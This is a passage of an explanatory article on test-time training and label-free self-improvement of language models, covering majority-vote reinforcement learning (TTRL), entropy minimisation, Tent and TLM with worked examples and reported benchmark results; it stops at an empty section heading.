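# Test-time training and self-improvement of language models without labels

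## What does it mean to train a model on its own test questions without answers?

Test-time training means updating a model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training) on the inputs it must answer, before or while it answers them. Normally, developers train a model once and keep its weights fixed while it is in use. In the label-free form, nobody supplies the correct answers, so the training signal comes from the model's own outputs, for example from how often its answers agree with one another or how concentrated its probabilities are.

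In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a language model trains on test questions using its own most frequent answers as labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on the thirty 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, wrote several dozen solutions to each problem. A program treated the most frequent final answer to each problem as correct, and a training algorithm changed the model's weights to make solutions ending in that answer more probable. After many rounds, the model answered the same thirty problems, and only these final answers were marked against the answer key. Accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, although every label came from a model that initially got about seven answers in eight wrong.

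Most experiments of this kind use open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their scores measure what a method adds to a given model, not how well the best current systems perform.

### Extra computation, test-time training and separate training pools

A model can do better on a hard question by using more computation, without any change to its weights. In a well-known method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the model samples many chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most frequent final answer. The hypothesis is that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answers more often than faulty ones do. Because the weights stay the same, the extra computation on one question doesn't help the model answer the next.

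Test-time training changes the model's weights. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a system as self-improving at test time only if feedback changes some stored state that the running system then uses again. This criterion excludes both the temporary memory a language model builds up as it reads a prompt and a company's logging of users' questions to train next year's model.

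Label-free training can also use a separate pool of questions, with the model then tested on questions it did not train on. The self-made labels work the same way, but the experiment measures whether the improvement carries over to new questions, as in ordinary machine learning. In test-time training, the model trains on the test questions themselves. This is not cheating in the usual sense, because the answers stay hidden. Still, the resulting score reflects both the model and its training on that particular test, and a method that trains on all the questions at once needs the whole test in advance. A frozen model that sees each question once gets no such training, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

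The methods overlap a good deal. A majority vote is the final answer in self-consistency and the training target in TTRL, and the same training code can run on a test set or on a pool of questions. Researchers also use the terms differently. Zuo and colleagues count test-time training as one branch of "test-time scaling", whereas Niu and colleagues use that phrase for extra computation, typically without lasting changes to the model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the term "unsupervised RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) regardless of where the questions come from.

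Results from long training on a large, separate pool of problems may not apply to test-time training on a thirty-problem exam, and success on the exam is little evidence that training will work at scale. He et al. trained one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with majority-vote rewards in both settings. On the 40 problems of a 2023 competition, which also served as a test, accuracy rose and then held steady. On a pool of about 17,000 problems, it rose and then fell, a failure called collapse. The two settings differ in both the number of problems and whether they are test questions, but the number seems to matter more, because small random subsets of the larger pool did not cause collapse either.

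Two related lines of work are also called test-time training. The first trains a model on the solved examples that come with each visual puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), so it has labels. The second builds networks in which some weights change as the network reads a long text and serve as its memory of that text. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) distinguishes this second line from methods that adapt an existing model to a task.

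### Choices in the design

A model can be updated at test time on a single input, a batch, a whole test set or a stream of inputs that arrives over time. Using a single input allows an immediate answer, but the training signal is noisy, and repeating the optimisation for every question takes a lot of computation. A whole test set gives a steadier signal but has to be collected in advance. Zuo and colleagues used whole test sets, training separately on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A stream is harder to train on because its subject matter can change without warning. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), existing reinforcement-learning methods for language models avoid this difficulty by assuming a single domain.

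The operator can restore the original weights after each question or test set, or keep the updated weights for later inputs. Niu and colleagues stress that this choice is independent of how much material the system learns from. A system may learn from one input and keep the result for months, or learn from a long sequence and then discard everything it learned. Resetting limits a bad update to the question or test set that produced it, while keeping the weights lets both useful changes and errors build up.

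Test-time training can update all of a model's weights, which gives it the most freedom but also the most room to damage the model. It can instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original network stays fixed. An adapter takes little space to store and is easy to remove, but training fewer weights can save less in computing resources than one might expect. Niu and colleagues cite a measurement on an image classifier in which plain inference used 832 megabytes of memory and test-time training used 5,165, even though the training adjusted only the network's normalisation layers. Much of the memory goes to storing the intermediate results needed to update even a few weights.

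A deployed service receives many kinds of requests mixed together, which creates more decisions. *Agentic-TTT* lists whether to adapt the model for a given request, which method to use, and whether an earlier adaptation is good enough to reuse.

### Sampling, voting and scoring

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does, this distribution over responses to a prompt is called the policy. A rollout is one complete response that the policy produces during training.

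Suppose eight rollouts for one problem end in the answers 42, 42, 42, 17, 17, 9, 5 and 120. The true answer is 17, but the training program does not have it. The majority vote is 42, because "majority" here means only the most frequent answer, even if it gets just three of eight votes. If training then treats 42 as correct, 42 is called a pseudo-label.

Three measures of accuracy give very different pictures of these eight responses.

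- pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct. Two of the eight are, so it is 25%.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. For all eight it is 100%.
- maj@k is the accuracy of the majority vote over k responses. For all eight it is zero, because the vote went to 42.

To estimate pass@k without too much noise, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n responses, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones and compute

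pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct response. In the example, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The tempting shortcut of putting the measured 25% into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 68%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

pass@k describes the best of k responses as chosen by an oracle, someone who can already recognise the right one. Users seldom have an oracle. In the same work, a model fine-tuned to write short Python functions produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. Submitting only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and a single attempt solved 37.7%. The measures can also part company during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024)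 reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised maj@k and left pass@k where it was.

All these figures depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. One model tested by Chen and colleagues did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt and at 0.8 when it had a hundred, because varied responses help only when there are many attempts. Zuo and colleagues report pass@1 as an average over 16 responses per question at a temperature of 0.6.

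### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If a model gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it is about 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% about 0.08. Entropy minimisation trains a model to lower this value. The formula uses only the probabilities, so the entropy is 0.47 bits whether the answer at 90% is right or wrong. The method therefore assumes that confidence goes together with correctness, as Niu and colleagues openly state. With language models, researchers often compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and average it over the response, which is not the same as measuring the spread of the final answers.

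The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)].

If training turns a 50–50 split (Q) into a 90–10 split (P), the KL divergence is about 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions. In language model training, P is usually the current policy and Q the policy before training. Penalizing the divergence discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

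### From rewards to new weights

Policy-gradient methods turn rewards into changes of weights. They sample responses, score them, and then adjust the weights so that responses with better scores become more probable and those with worse scores less so. "Better" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward to expect, and this network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many of the label-free methods use. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. The advantage of response i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

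Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A response's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same advantage. If muddled reasoning happens to reach a high-scoring answer, training therefore reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. GRPO also limits how much one update can raise the objective by changing a token's probability, and it subtracts a KL penalty from the objective.

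In the example above, suppose each rollout ending in 42 earns a reward of 1 and every other rollout earns 0. This reward is intrinsic, meaning that a program computes it from the model's outputs alone. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the three rollouts ending in 42 each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. The gold reward, computed from the answer key, would have given the two rollouts ending in 17 an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58. The intrinsic reward therefore reinforces the wrong answer, 42, and penalizes the correct answer, 17.

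Researchers track such errors with two quantities. Label accuracy is the share of prompts whose pseudo-label is correct, and this prompt counts as a failure. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose intrinsic reward equals the gold reward. Here it is three in eight, because only the rollouts ending in 9, 5 and 120 earn the same reward, zero, under both.

When nearly all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the few exceptions advantages of large magnitude. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the one that differs receives −2.65 and each of the others only +0.38. If all eight agree, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Implementations avoid this with a small positive constant, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Every advantage is then zero, and apart from any KL penalty the prompt no longer changes the weights, whether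 the unanimous answer is right or wrong.

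## Where did the idea come from, and what can a model learn from the input text alone?

Training a model on its own confident outputs is older than language models. He et al. trace the idea through image classification to semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, examined what the unlabelled examples can contribute. The usual objective, which maximises the probability of the known labels, takes nothing from them. They become useful only with some assumption about how inputs relate to classes. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little, so a good classifier should seldom be in doubt. Their training maximises

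Σ log P(correct class | x) − λ Σ H(x),

where the first sum runs over the labelled examples and the second over the unlabelled ones. H(x) is the entropy of the predicted classes for input x, and λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. Entropy is highest near the boundary between two classes, so the second term pushes the boundary away from places where many examples lie.

On artificial data with two classes, the average error was 14.9% when the classifier ignored the unlabelled examples, 14.1% with the entropy term, and 10.4% when it had every label. The term helped most where the classes barely overlapped. Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case that violated their assumption, in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster of examples. The entropy term did no harm there, but only because its weight, λ, had been chosen by testing on the labelled examples and was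 close to zero. Label-free adaptation has no labelled examples for choosing λ this way.

Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) used a simpler method, which takes the most probable class for each unlabelled example and trains on it as if it were the true label. Lee described this as "in effect equivalent to Entropy Regularization". If a classifier splits its probability 60–40 between two classes, both methods push the split towards 100–0.

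### Learning from a rotated test image

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, moved the extra training to test time. They wanted image classifiers to cope with distribution shift, meaning test images that differ from the training images, for example through noise or blur. A program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. This training signal needs no human labels and does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

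The network has shared lower layers and two branches, one that identifies objects and one that identifies how an image has been rotated. Developers first train both branches together on ordinary labelled images. When a test image arrives, the program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, which changes the shared layers. The network then classifies the image, and the program discards the changes. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes for the next image. On a re-collected version of a standard test set, which people see as no different from the original, the error was 15.9%, compared with 16.7% for the same network with frozen weights. On many kinds of corrupted images, the online version more than tripled accuracy.

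It isn't obvious that practice at naming angles should help with naming objects. Sun and colleagues gave a condition for it. A small training step of size η on the rotation task changes the error measure (the loss) of the object task by about

−η ⟨∇L_object, ∇L_rotation⟩.

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. The bracket is their inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. For smooth, convex losses, Sun and colleagues proved that a small enough step reduces the object loss whenever this product exceeds a positive threshold. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex, but over 75 sets of corrupted images the product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy.

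In a test on video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on airplanes, where such a link was missing, at 70.2%. Black margins on most of the airplane images revealed the rotation, and a plane against open sky often offers no clue to which way is up, so solving the rotation task taught the network little about airplanes.

### Tent and the entropy of predictions

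*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) dropped the auxiliary task and went back to entropy. The method needs no special training beforehand and no labelled data. It works on the network's normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a common scale. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each signal, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β.

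1. It freezes every weight except the γ and β values, which make up less than 1% of the total, and discards the means and standard deviations stored during training.
2. It passes a batch of test images (64 in the largest experiment) through the network, computes new means and standard deviations from that batch, and outputs predictions.
3. It computes the entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower it.
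4. It moves on to the next batch. Each step affects only later batches, because the predictions for the current one are already out.

On ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to photographs at five severity levels, Tent had an error of 44.0%. Recomputing the means and standard deviations without the entropy step gave 49.9%, and the best earlier method that trained on noisy images gave 50.2%.

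Entropy minimisation accounts for only part of Tent's improvement. On the most severe corruptions of a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted network had an error of 40.8%. Rescaling the signals with new means and standard deviations reduced the error to 17.3%, and the entropy step reduced it to 14.3%. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from rescaling, which involves no learning from predictions.

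The entropy objective has trivial solutions. For a single image, entropy falls to zero if the network puts all its probability on the class it already ranks highest. Wang and colleagues train on batches to prevent this, since the same γ and β must apply to every image. But entropy is also zero if the network assigns every image to the same class with full certainty. Updating only a few parameters makes that outcome harder to reach, and in their analysis updating all parameters never improved on the unadapted network. Tent also failed on a hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, where it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

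### Collapse in image classifiers

Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images and used batches of 64 or 128, but a system in use may receive only a few images at a time, in any order. Means and standard deviations calculated from so few images are inaccurate, which is why Sun and colleagues had avoided batch-based normalisation in their own network. A shift in the balance of classes causes a similar problem. If most of a batch shows dogs, the new statistics reflect the features of dogs as well as the blur or noise, and rescaling removes some of the features that distinguish dogs from other classes.

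Long streams add a further risk because each update starts from the weights left by the last one. Confident mistakes change the weights, which then produce the next predictions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a 2024 survey, identifies this accumulation of errors as a risk of entropy minimisation. At the extreme, the network gives nearly every image the same label.

Several methods try to limit the damage from bad updates. EATA, a successor to Tent, trains only on images whose entropy is below a threshold, because its developers found that training on uncertain predictions can make the model worse. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), SAR uses the same filter and also steers the network towards flat regions of the entropy loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. STAMP adapts on a stable memory bank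 of samples rather than on the latest batch alone.

Filtering by entropy misses confident mistakes, because their entropy is low. Periodically restoring the original weights avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on telling good predictions from bad.

### Training on similar texts

A language model can learn from text without treating its own predictions as correct, because the next token in any passage serves as the label. Developers pre-train models this way and can use the same procedure at test time.

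In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) applied test-time training to texts similar to the test input. They converted the 210 million training texts of the Pile, a large public collection, into vectors that lie close together when the texts are alike. For each test passage, their system finds the 50 nearest texts and trains the model on them one at a time, nearest first. It takes one gradient step per text, or several if the text is too long to process at once. After scoring the test passage, it restores the model's original weights.

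The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of the text using the model's probabilities. Lower is better. For GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.85 over the whole collection and from 1.95 to 0.51 on computer code. Putting the retrieved texts into the prompt instead, with no training, gave 1.06 overall. But GPT-2 had not learned to use retrieved texts this way, so the comparison doesn't show how well retrieval can work in a model built for it.

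Hardt and Sun also tried training on the input alone, a method known as dynamic evaluation. The model trains on the first half of a passage and then predicts the second half. Bits per byte fell to 1.03 overall and to 1.29 on code, but rose from 1.96 to 2.13 on proceedings of the European Parliament. The model began to overfit after seven steps. A single passage evidently holds some useful information about what comes next, but much less than 50 similar passages do.

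Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the work with 20 neighbours and confirmed the main pattern. They also showed that the results depend heavily on what the model had already been trained on. On the parliamentary texts, bits per byte fell to 68% of the original value for the smallest GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, but rose to 113% for GPT-Neo, which had been trained on all of it. For a newer 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with undisclosed training data, the figure fell to 78% on mathematical text, and each test item took about 130 seconds on their hardware.

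Much of the gain therefore seems to come from material that the model lacked. This makes the method closer to choosing extra training data at test time than to self-improvement, and it requires a large database. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, and Hardt and Sun left open whether the same training improves performance on other tasks.

### Training on the questions themselves

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, removed the database and measured answers. Their method, TLM, trains a model on the text of the test questions. It lowers the perplexity of each question x, which for T tokens is

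P(x) = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)].

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Their case for why this should improve the answer has the same form as the argument about rotated images. One small training step of size η on the question changes the log-probability of the correct answer y to

log P_new(y | x) ≈ log P_old(y | x) + η ⟨∇ log P(x), ∇ log P(y | x)⟩.

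If the inner product is positive, learning to predict the question also makes the correct answer more probable. Hu and colleagues assume this holds when question and answer are closely related in meaning. They checked the assumption with Llama 3.1 8B on 400 batches of specialist questions and answers, and found a product of zero or more in 98.75% of cases. The check requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it on a real test question before training.

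TLM trains only on questions with a perplexity above P₀ = e³, or about 20, on the reasoning that the model has little left to learn from text it already predicts well. It gives each of these questions a weight of 0.1 × P(x)/P₀, so a question with a perplexity of 40 gets a weight of about 0.2 and one at 200 gets about 1. EATA does the opposite and keeps the inputs on which the model is most certain. Each rule suits its method's training target. EATA trains on the network's own predictions, which are less reliable when the network is unsure, whereas TLM trains on the actual wording of the question.

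The updates go into a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two small matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the small ones. One of the small matrices starts at zero, so the adapter does not affect the model until training begins. After training on specialist questions, models with a LoRA adapter kept more of their skill at school mathematics than models with all their weights updated.

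Hu and colleagues built the AdaptEval benchmark from four specialist subjects, three sets of general instructions and three sets of reasoning problems. They scored the first two groups with ROUGE-Lsum, which measures from 0 to 1 how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on the specialist subjects. In the last column, the model answered questions as they arrived and updated its weights once every 100 questions.

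| Subject | Original model | Tent | EATA | TLM | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.126 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

TLM raised all four scores, while Tent and EATA usually made the model much worse. Part of the reason may be that Llama normalises each token's signals separately, without batch statistics. It therefore has no equivalent of the rescaling that produced most of the improvement in image classifiers, so only the entropy step remains.

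The headline improvement of "at least 20%" on specialist subjects is relative, so a rise from 0.245 to 0.294 would satisfy it. One published result, Llama 2 13B's 15.9% gain on finance, falls short. ROUGE measures overlap with the wording of the reference answers, so a model could score higher by writing more like them without knowing more medicine. The gains seem to depend heavily on having all the questions in advance, since the improvements in medicine and finance shrink to about 5 or 6% in the online column. The selection rule contributes little to accuracy, as the geography score would have been 0.319 without it instead of 0.321. Its main benefit is in the online setting, where it skipped about 70% of the updates.

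Results vary more on reasoning problems, where only an exact answer counts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TLM raised Llama 3.2 3B from 77.6% to 91.0% and Llama 3 8B from 76.1% to 80.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B only from 83.8% to 84.2%, slightly below the 84.6% it reached with Tent. Tent generally did little damage on reasoning problems. Hu and colleagues trained TLM on them with a learning rate 50 times lower than on the other tasks. If they also lowered it for Tent, the smaller updates may explain why it did little damage.

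### When learning the question should not help

The argument for TLM fails when the two gradients are unrelated or opposed. A specialist question and its answer are likely to share terms, so learning to predict the question plausibly helps the model predict the answer. But a competition problem may be a single plain sentence that any model predicts easily, with all the difficulty in the solution. Getting better at predicting "Find the number of ordered pairs" does little to help the model solve the problem. As in the airplane problem, a model can master the training task without learning anything relevant.

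The approach also treats every question as text to imitate, even if it rests on a false premise or contains garbled characters or instructions planted by an attacker. Such text often has a high perplexity, and TLM gives the largest weights to high-perplexity inputs. Hu and colleagues tested clean benchmark questions, so we don't know how often this would matter in practice. Even when the gradients agree, the formula holds only for small steps. Enough training on a few questions can overfit the model to their wording, as happened in dynamic evaluation after seven steps.

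### From questions to answers

A model cannot learn from a question's wording which of its possible solutions to prefer, so that signal has to come from the solutions. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, applied pseudo-labels to this problem using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question in a training set. A program found the most frequent final answer and kept every solution that reached it, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these solutions. They used no answer key, although the prompts included a few worked examples written by people.

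On separate GSM8K test questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy with one solution per question from 56.5% to 73.5%. This nearly matched the 74.4% that a majority vote over 32 solutions had scored before training. A majority vote after training scored 82.1%. Training on questions from six datasets together also improved the model on other tasks, such as AQUA, a set of algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 35.8% to 39.0%.

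Wrong majorities did limited harm, partly because they tended to be small. Huang and colleagues found that the more of the 32 solutions agreed, the more likely their answer was to be correct. Better-supported answers also carried more weight in training without any explicit rule, because an answer with 30 votes added 30 solutions to the training data and one with eight votes added eight. The written reasoning mattered too, since accuracy with one solution reached only 61.6% when the researchers trained on the final answers alone.

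Huang and colleagues took a majority vote once, before training, and then trained the model only to imitate the solutions that reached the winning answer. TTRL repeats the vote as the model changes and also makes the losing answers less probable.

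## How does TTRL work, and how much does it gain?

Zuo and colleagues released TTRL in April 2025, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted their paper that September. TTRL's code differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only in the reward function. Normally a program checks each final answer against the answer key, but in TTRL it checks each one against the result of the vote.

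### One round of training

For each problem, one round has six steps.

1. The current model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
3. The program counts the answers and takes the most frequent one, y*, as the pseudo-label.
4. A response with final answer a receives the reward R(a, y*), which is 1 if a = y* and 0 otherwise.
5. The program keeps 32 of the 64 responses, turns their rewards into advantages with GRPO, and updates the model's weights.
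6. When the same problem comes round again, the updated model writes 64 new responses and the program takes a new vote.

The training objective is to find weights θ that maximise the expected reward on each problem x,

E[R(a, y*)], with responses drawn from the policy π_θ(· | x),

and each update takes a step of size η up its gradient:

θ ← θ + η ∇E[R(a, y*)].

Since the reward is either 1 or 0, its expected value is the probability that the model answers y*. During an update, the program treats y* as fixed, even though the same model produced it. If y* is correct, the update is the same as it would be with an answer key. Otherwise, the update makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong answer.

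Voting with 64 responses and training on 32 saves computation, because a large vote gives a steadier label and the weight update needs fewer examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what extra votes can achieve in a simplified case with two possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m responses misses the answer the model favours in the long run is at most

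exp[−2m(ρ − ½)²].

With ρ = 0.7, this limit is 26% for 17 votes and 0.6% for 65. The limit is the same with ρ = 0.3, but the favoured answer is wrong, so a larger vote makes a wrong label almost certain. More responses reduce random sampling error but don't correct the model's systematic mistakes.

### A vote among eight responses

Suppose eight rollouts for one problem give the answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The pseudo-label is 12, so the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each response ending in 12 therefore gets an advantage of +0.77, and each of the other three gets −1.29.

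These numbers are the same whether or not 12 is right. If 12 is right, the model gets the same training it would have got from the answer key. If the true answer is 15, training penalises the two solutions that correctly end in 15 as heavily as the one ending in 9.

Now suppose that six responses in the next vote answer 12. The advantages become +0.58 for agreeing and −1.73 for disagreeing, so the penalty for each disagreeing response has grown, but the total push on the model has shrunk. In a group of N rollouts of which a share p agrees with the label, the positive advantages add up to N√[p(1 − p)] and the negative ones to −N√[p(1 − p)]. Both sums are largest in magnitude when half the responses agree, and they fall to zero when all of them do.

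A new vote can also change the label. If training on other problems makes the model better at the relevant algebra, 15 may gain votes and eventually get the most, and training will then reinforce it.

### Gains in the first experiments

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on four benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and AMC has 83 from an easier series of school contests. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The table gives pass@1 in per cent before and after training.

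| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
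| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

The abstract reports an improvement of about 211% on AIME for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is a gain of 27.3 percentage points, or roughly eight more problems out of 30. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the small changes in the two Mistral models mean little.

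The gains are largest for Qwen models on mathematics. Llama and Mistral models improved too, mostly by 5 to 15 points on AMC and MATH-500. On GPQA the changes were small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had gained the most on AIME, got slightly worse. The method may suit multiple choice less well, because wrong answers are more likely to agree when there are only a few options.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL "naturally scales" with model size because larger models produce more accurate votes. Their results support this from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but less convincingly from 7 to 32 billion, where the larger model finished at 24.0% on AIME and the smaller at 23.3%.

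TTRL improves even reasoning models, which have already been through expensive training to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, in the last row of the table, gained 17.5 points on AIME. Two others, including Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, gained about ten points each.

The measured gain also depends on how the model is scored. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed at 20.0%, although its score for sampled responses doubled. Training apparently made the smaller model sample correct answers more often without increasing the number of problems it solved with greedy decoding. The AIME results seem fairly repeatable, since the project's code page lists three further runs with greedy scores of 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem.

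Zuo and colleagues also compare TTRL with models trained from the same base on labelled data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained on 3.1 million labelled examples, scored 16.7% on AIME with greedy decoding, against 43.3% for TTRL. Zuo and colleagues concede that the comparison seems unfair, because TTRL trained on the test questions.

### Passing the first vote

Two other reference lines are more informative about the method. One is the accuracy of the initial model's majority vote, its maj@n. If that vote is right on 40 problems out of 100, a model that learns to give the winning answer every time will score 40%, however low its single-response accuracy was before. The initial vote therefore looks like a ceiling for any model trained on it. The results of Huang and colleagues are consistent with this, since PaLM's accuracy with one solution ended just below that of its original vote.

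TTRL improved models beyond the apparent ceiling of their initial majority-vote accuracy. On AMC, the average accuracy of a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above the initial model's majority vote over 16 responses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single response after training was on average more accurate than a majority vote over 64 responses before training, on every benchmark in the comparison.

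This is surprising because the model must have learned to solve problems for which its first label was wrong, even though imitating that label could only have made it worse at them. This happened partly because the vote improved. On AMC, the smaller model's majority accuracy rose throughout training along with its average accuracy, so later rounds used better labels than earlier ones.

The margin over the initial vote varies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes were right on 37% of AIME problems at the start of training, and its final score was 40.2%, a difference of about one problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, on AMC with their own variant of vote-based training. Afterward, the model solved most of the problems that its initial vote had solved and only occasionally solved others. An untuned base model may be able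 to improve more on its initial vote, perhaps because many of its early answers are badly presented or unfinished.

### Approaching training with the true answers

The other reference line comes from reinforcement learning on the test questions with the true answers as labels, which Zuo and colleagues call "RL (leakage)". This is not a fair test score, but the method differs from TTRL only in the source of the labels, so the gap between their results measures how much wrong labels lower TTRL's score.

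On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with majority-vote rewards and training with true answers gave similar accuracy throughout. He et al. similarly found, on their pool of 17,000 problems, that majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat true answers on three contests before accuracy fell.

MATH-500 favours TTRL in this comparison, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ends up solving more than four-fifths of the problems, so many of its labels are correct and training on the true answers helps less. We can't infer from a small gap on MATH-500 how much better training on true answers would have done on AIME, where most of the initial labels were wrong.

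### Transfer to other questions

A model trained on a test's questions could memorise its own answers to them. To check for this, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and measured its greedy accuracy on the others, which rose substantially in every case. In a smaller experiment by He and colleagues, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 40 problems from a 2023 contest also improved its performance on AIME 2024.

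Memorised answers to one set of problems would not help on another, so the model must have learned something more general. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence against overfitting. But the model did not necessarily get better at mathematics, because learning to finish a solution and present the answer in the expected form would also help on every benchmark.

If the improvement transfers to related questions, an operator can train the model once and use it to answer many later ones.

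### Effect of difficulty

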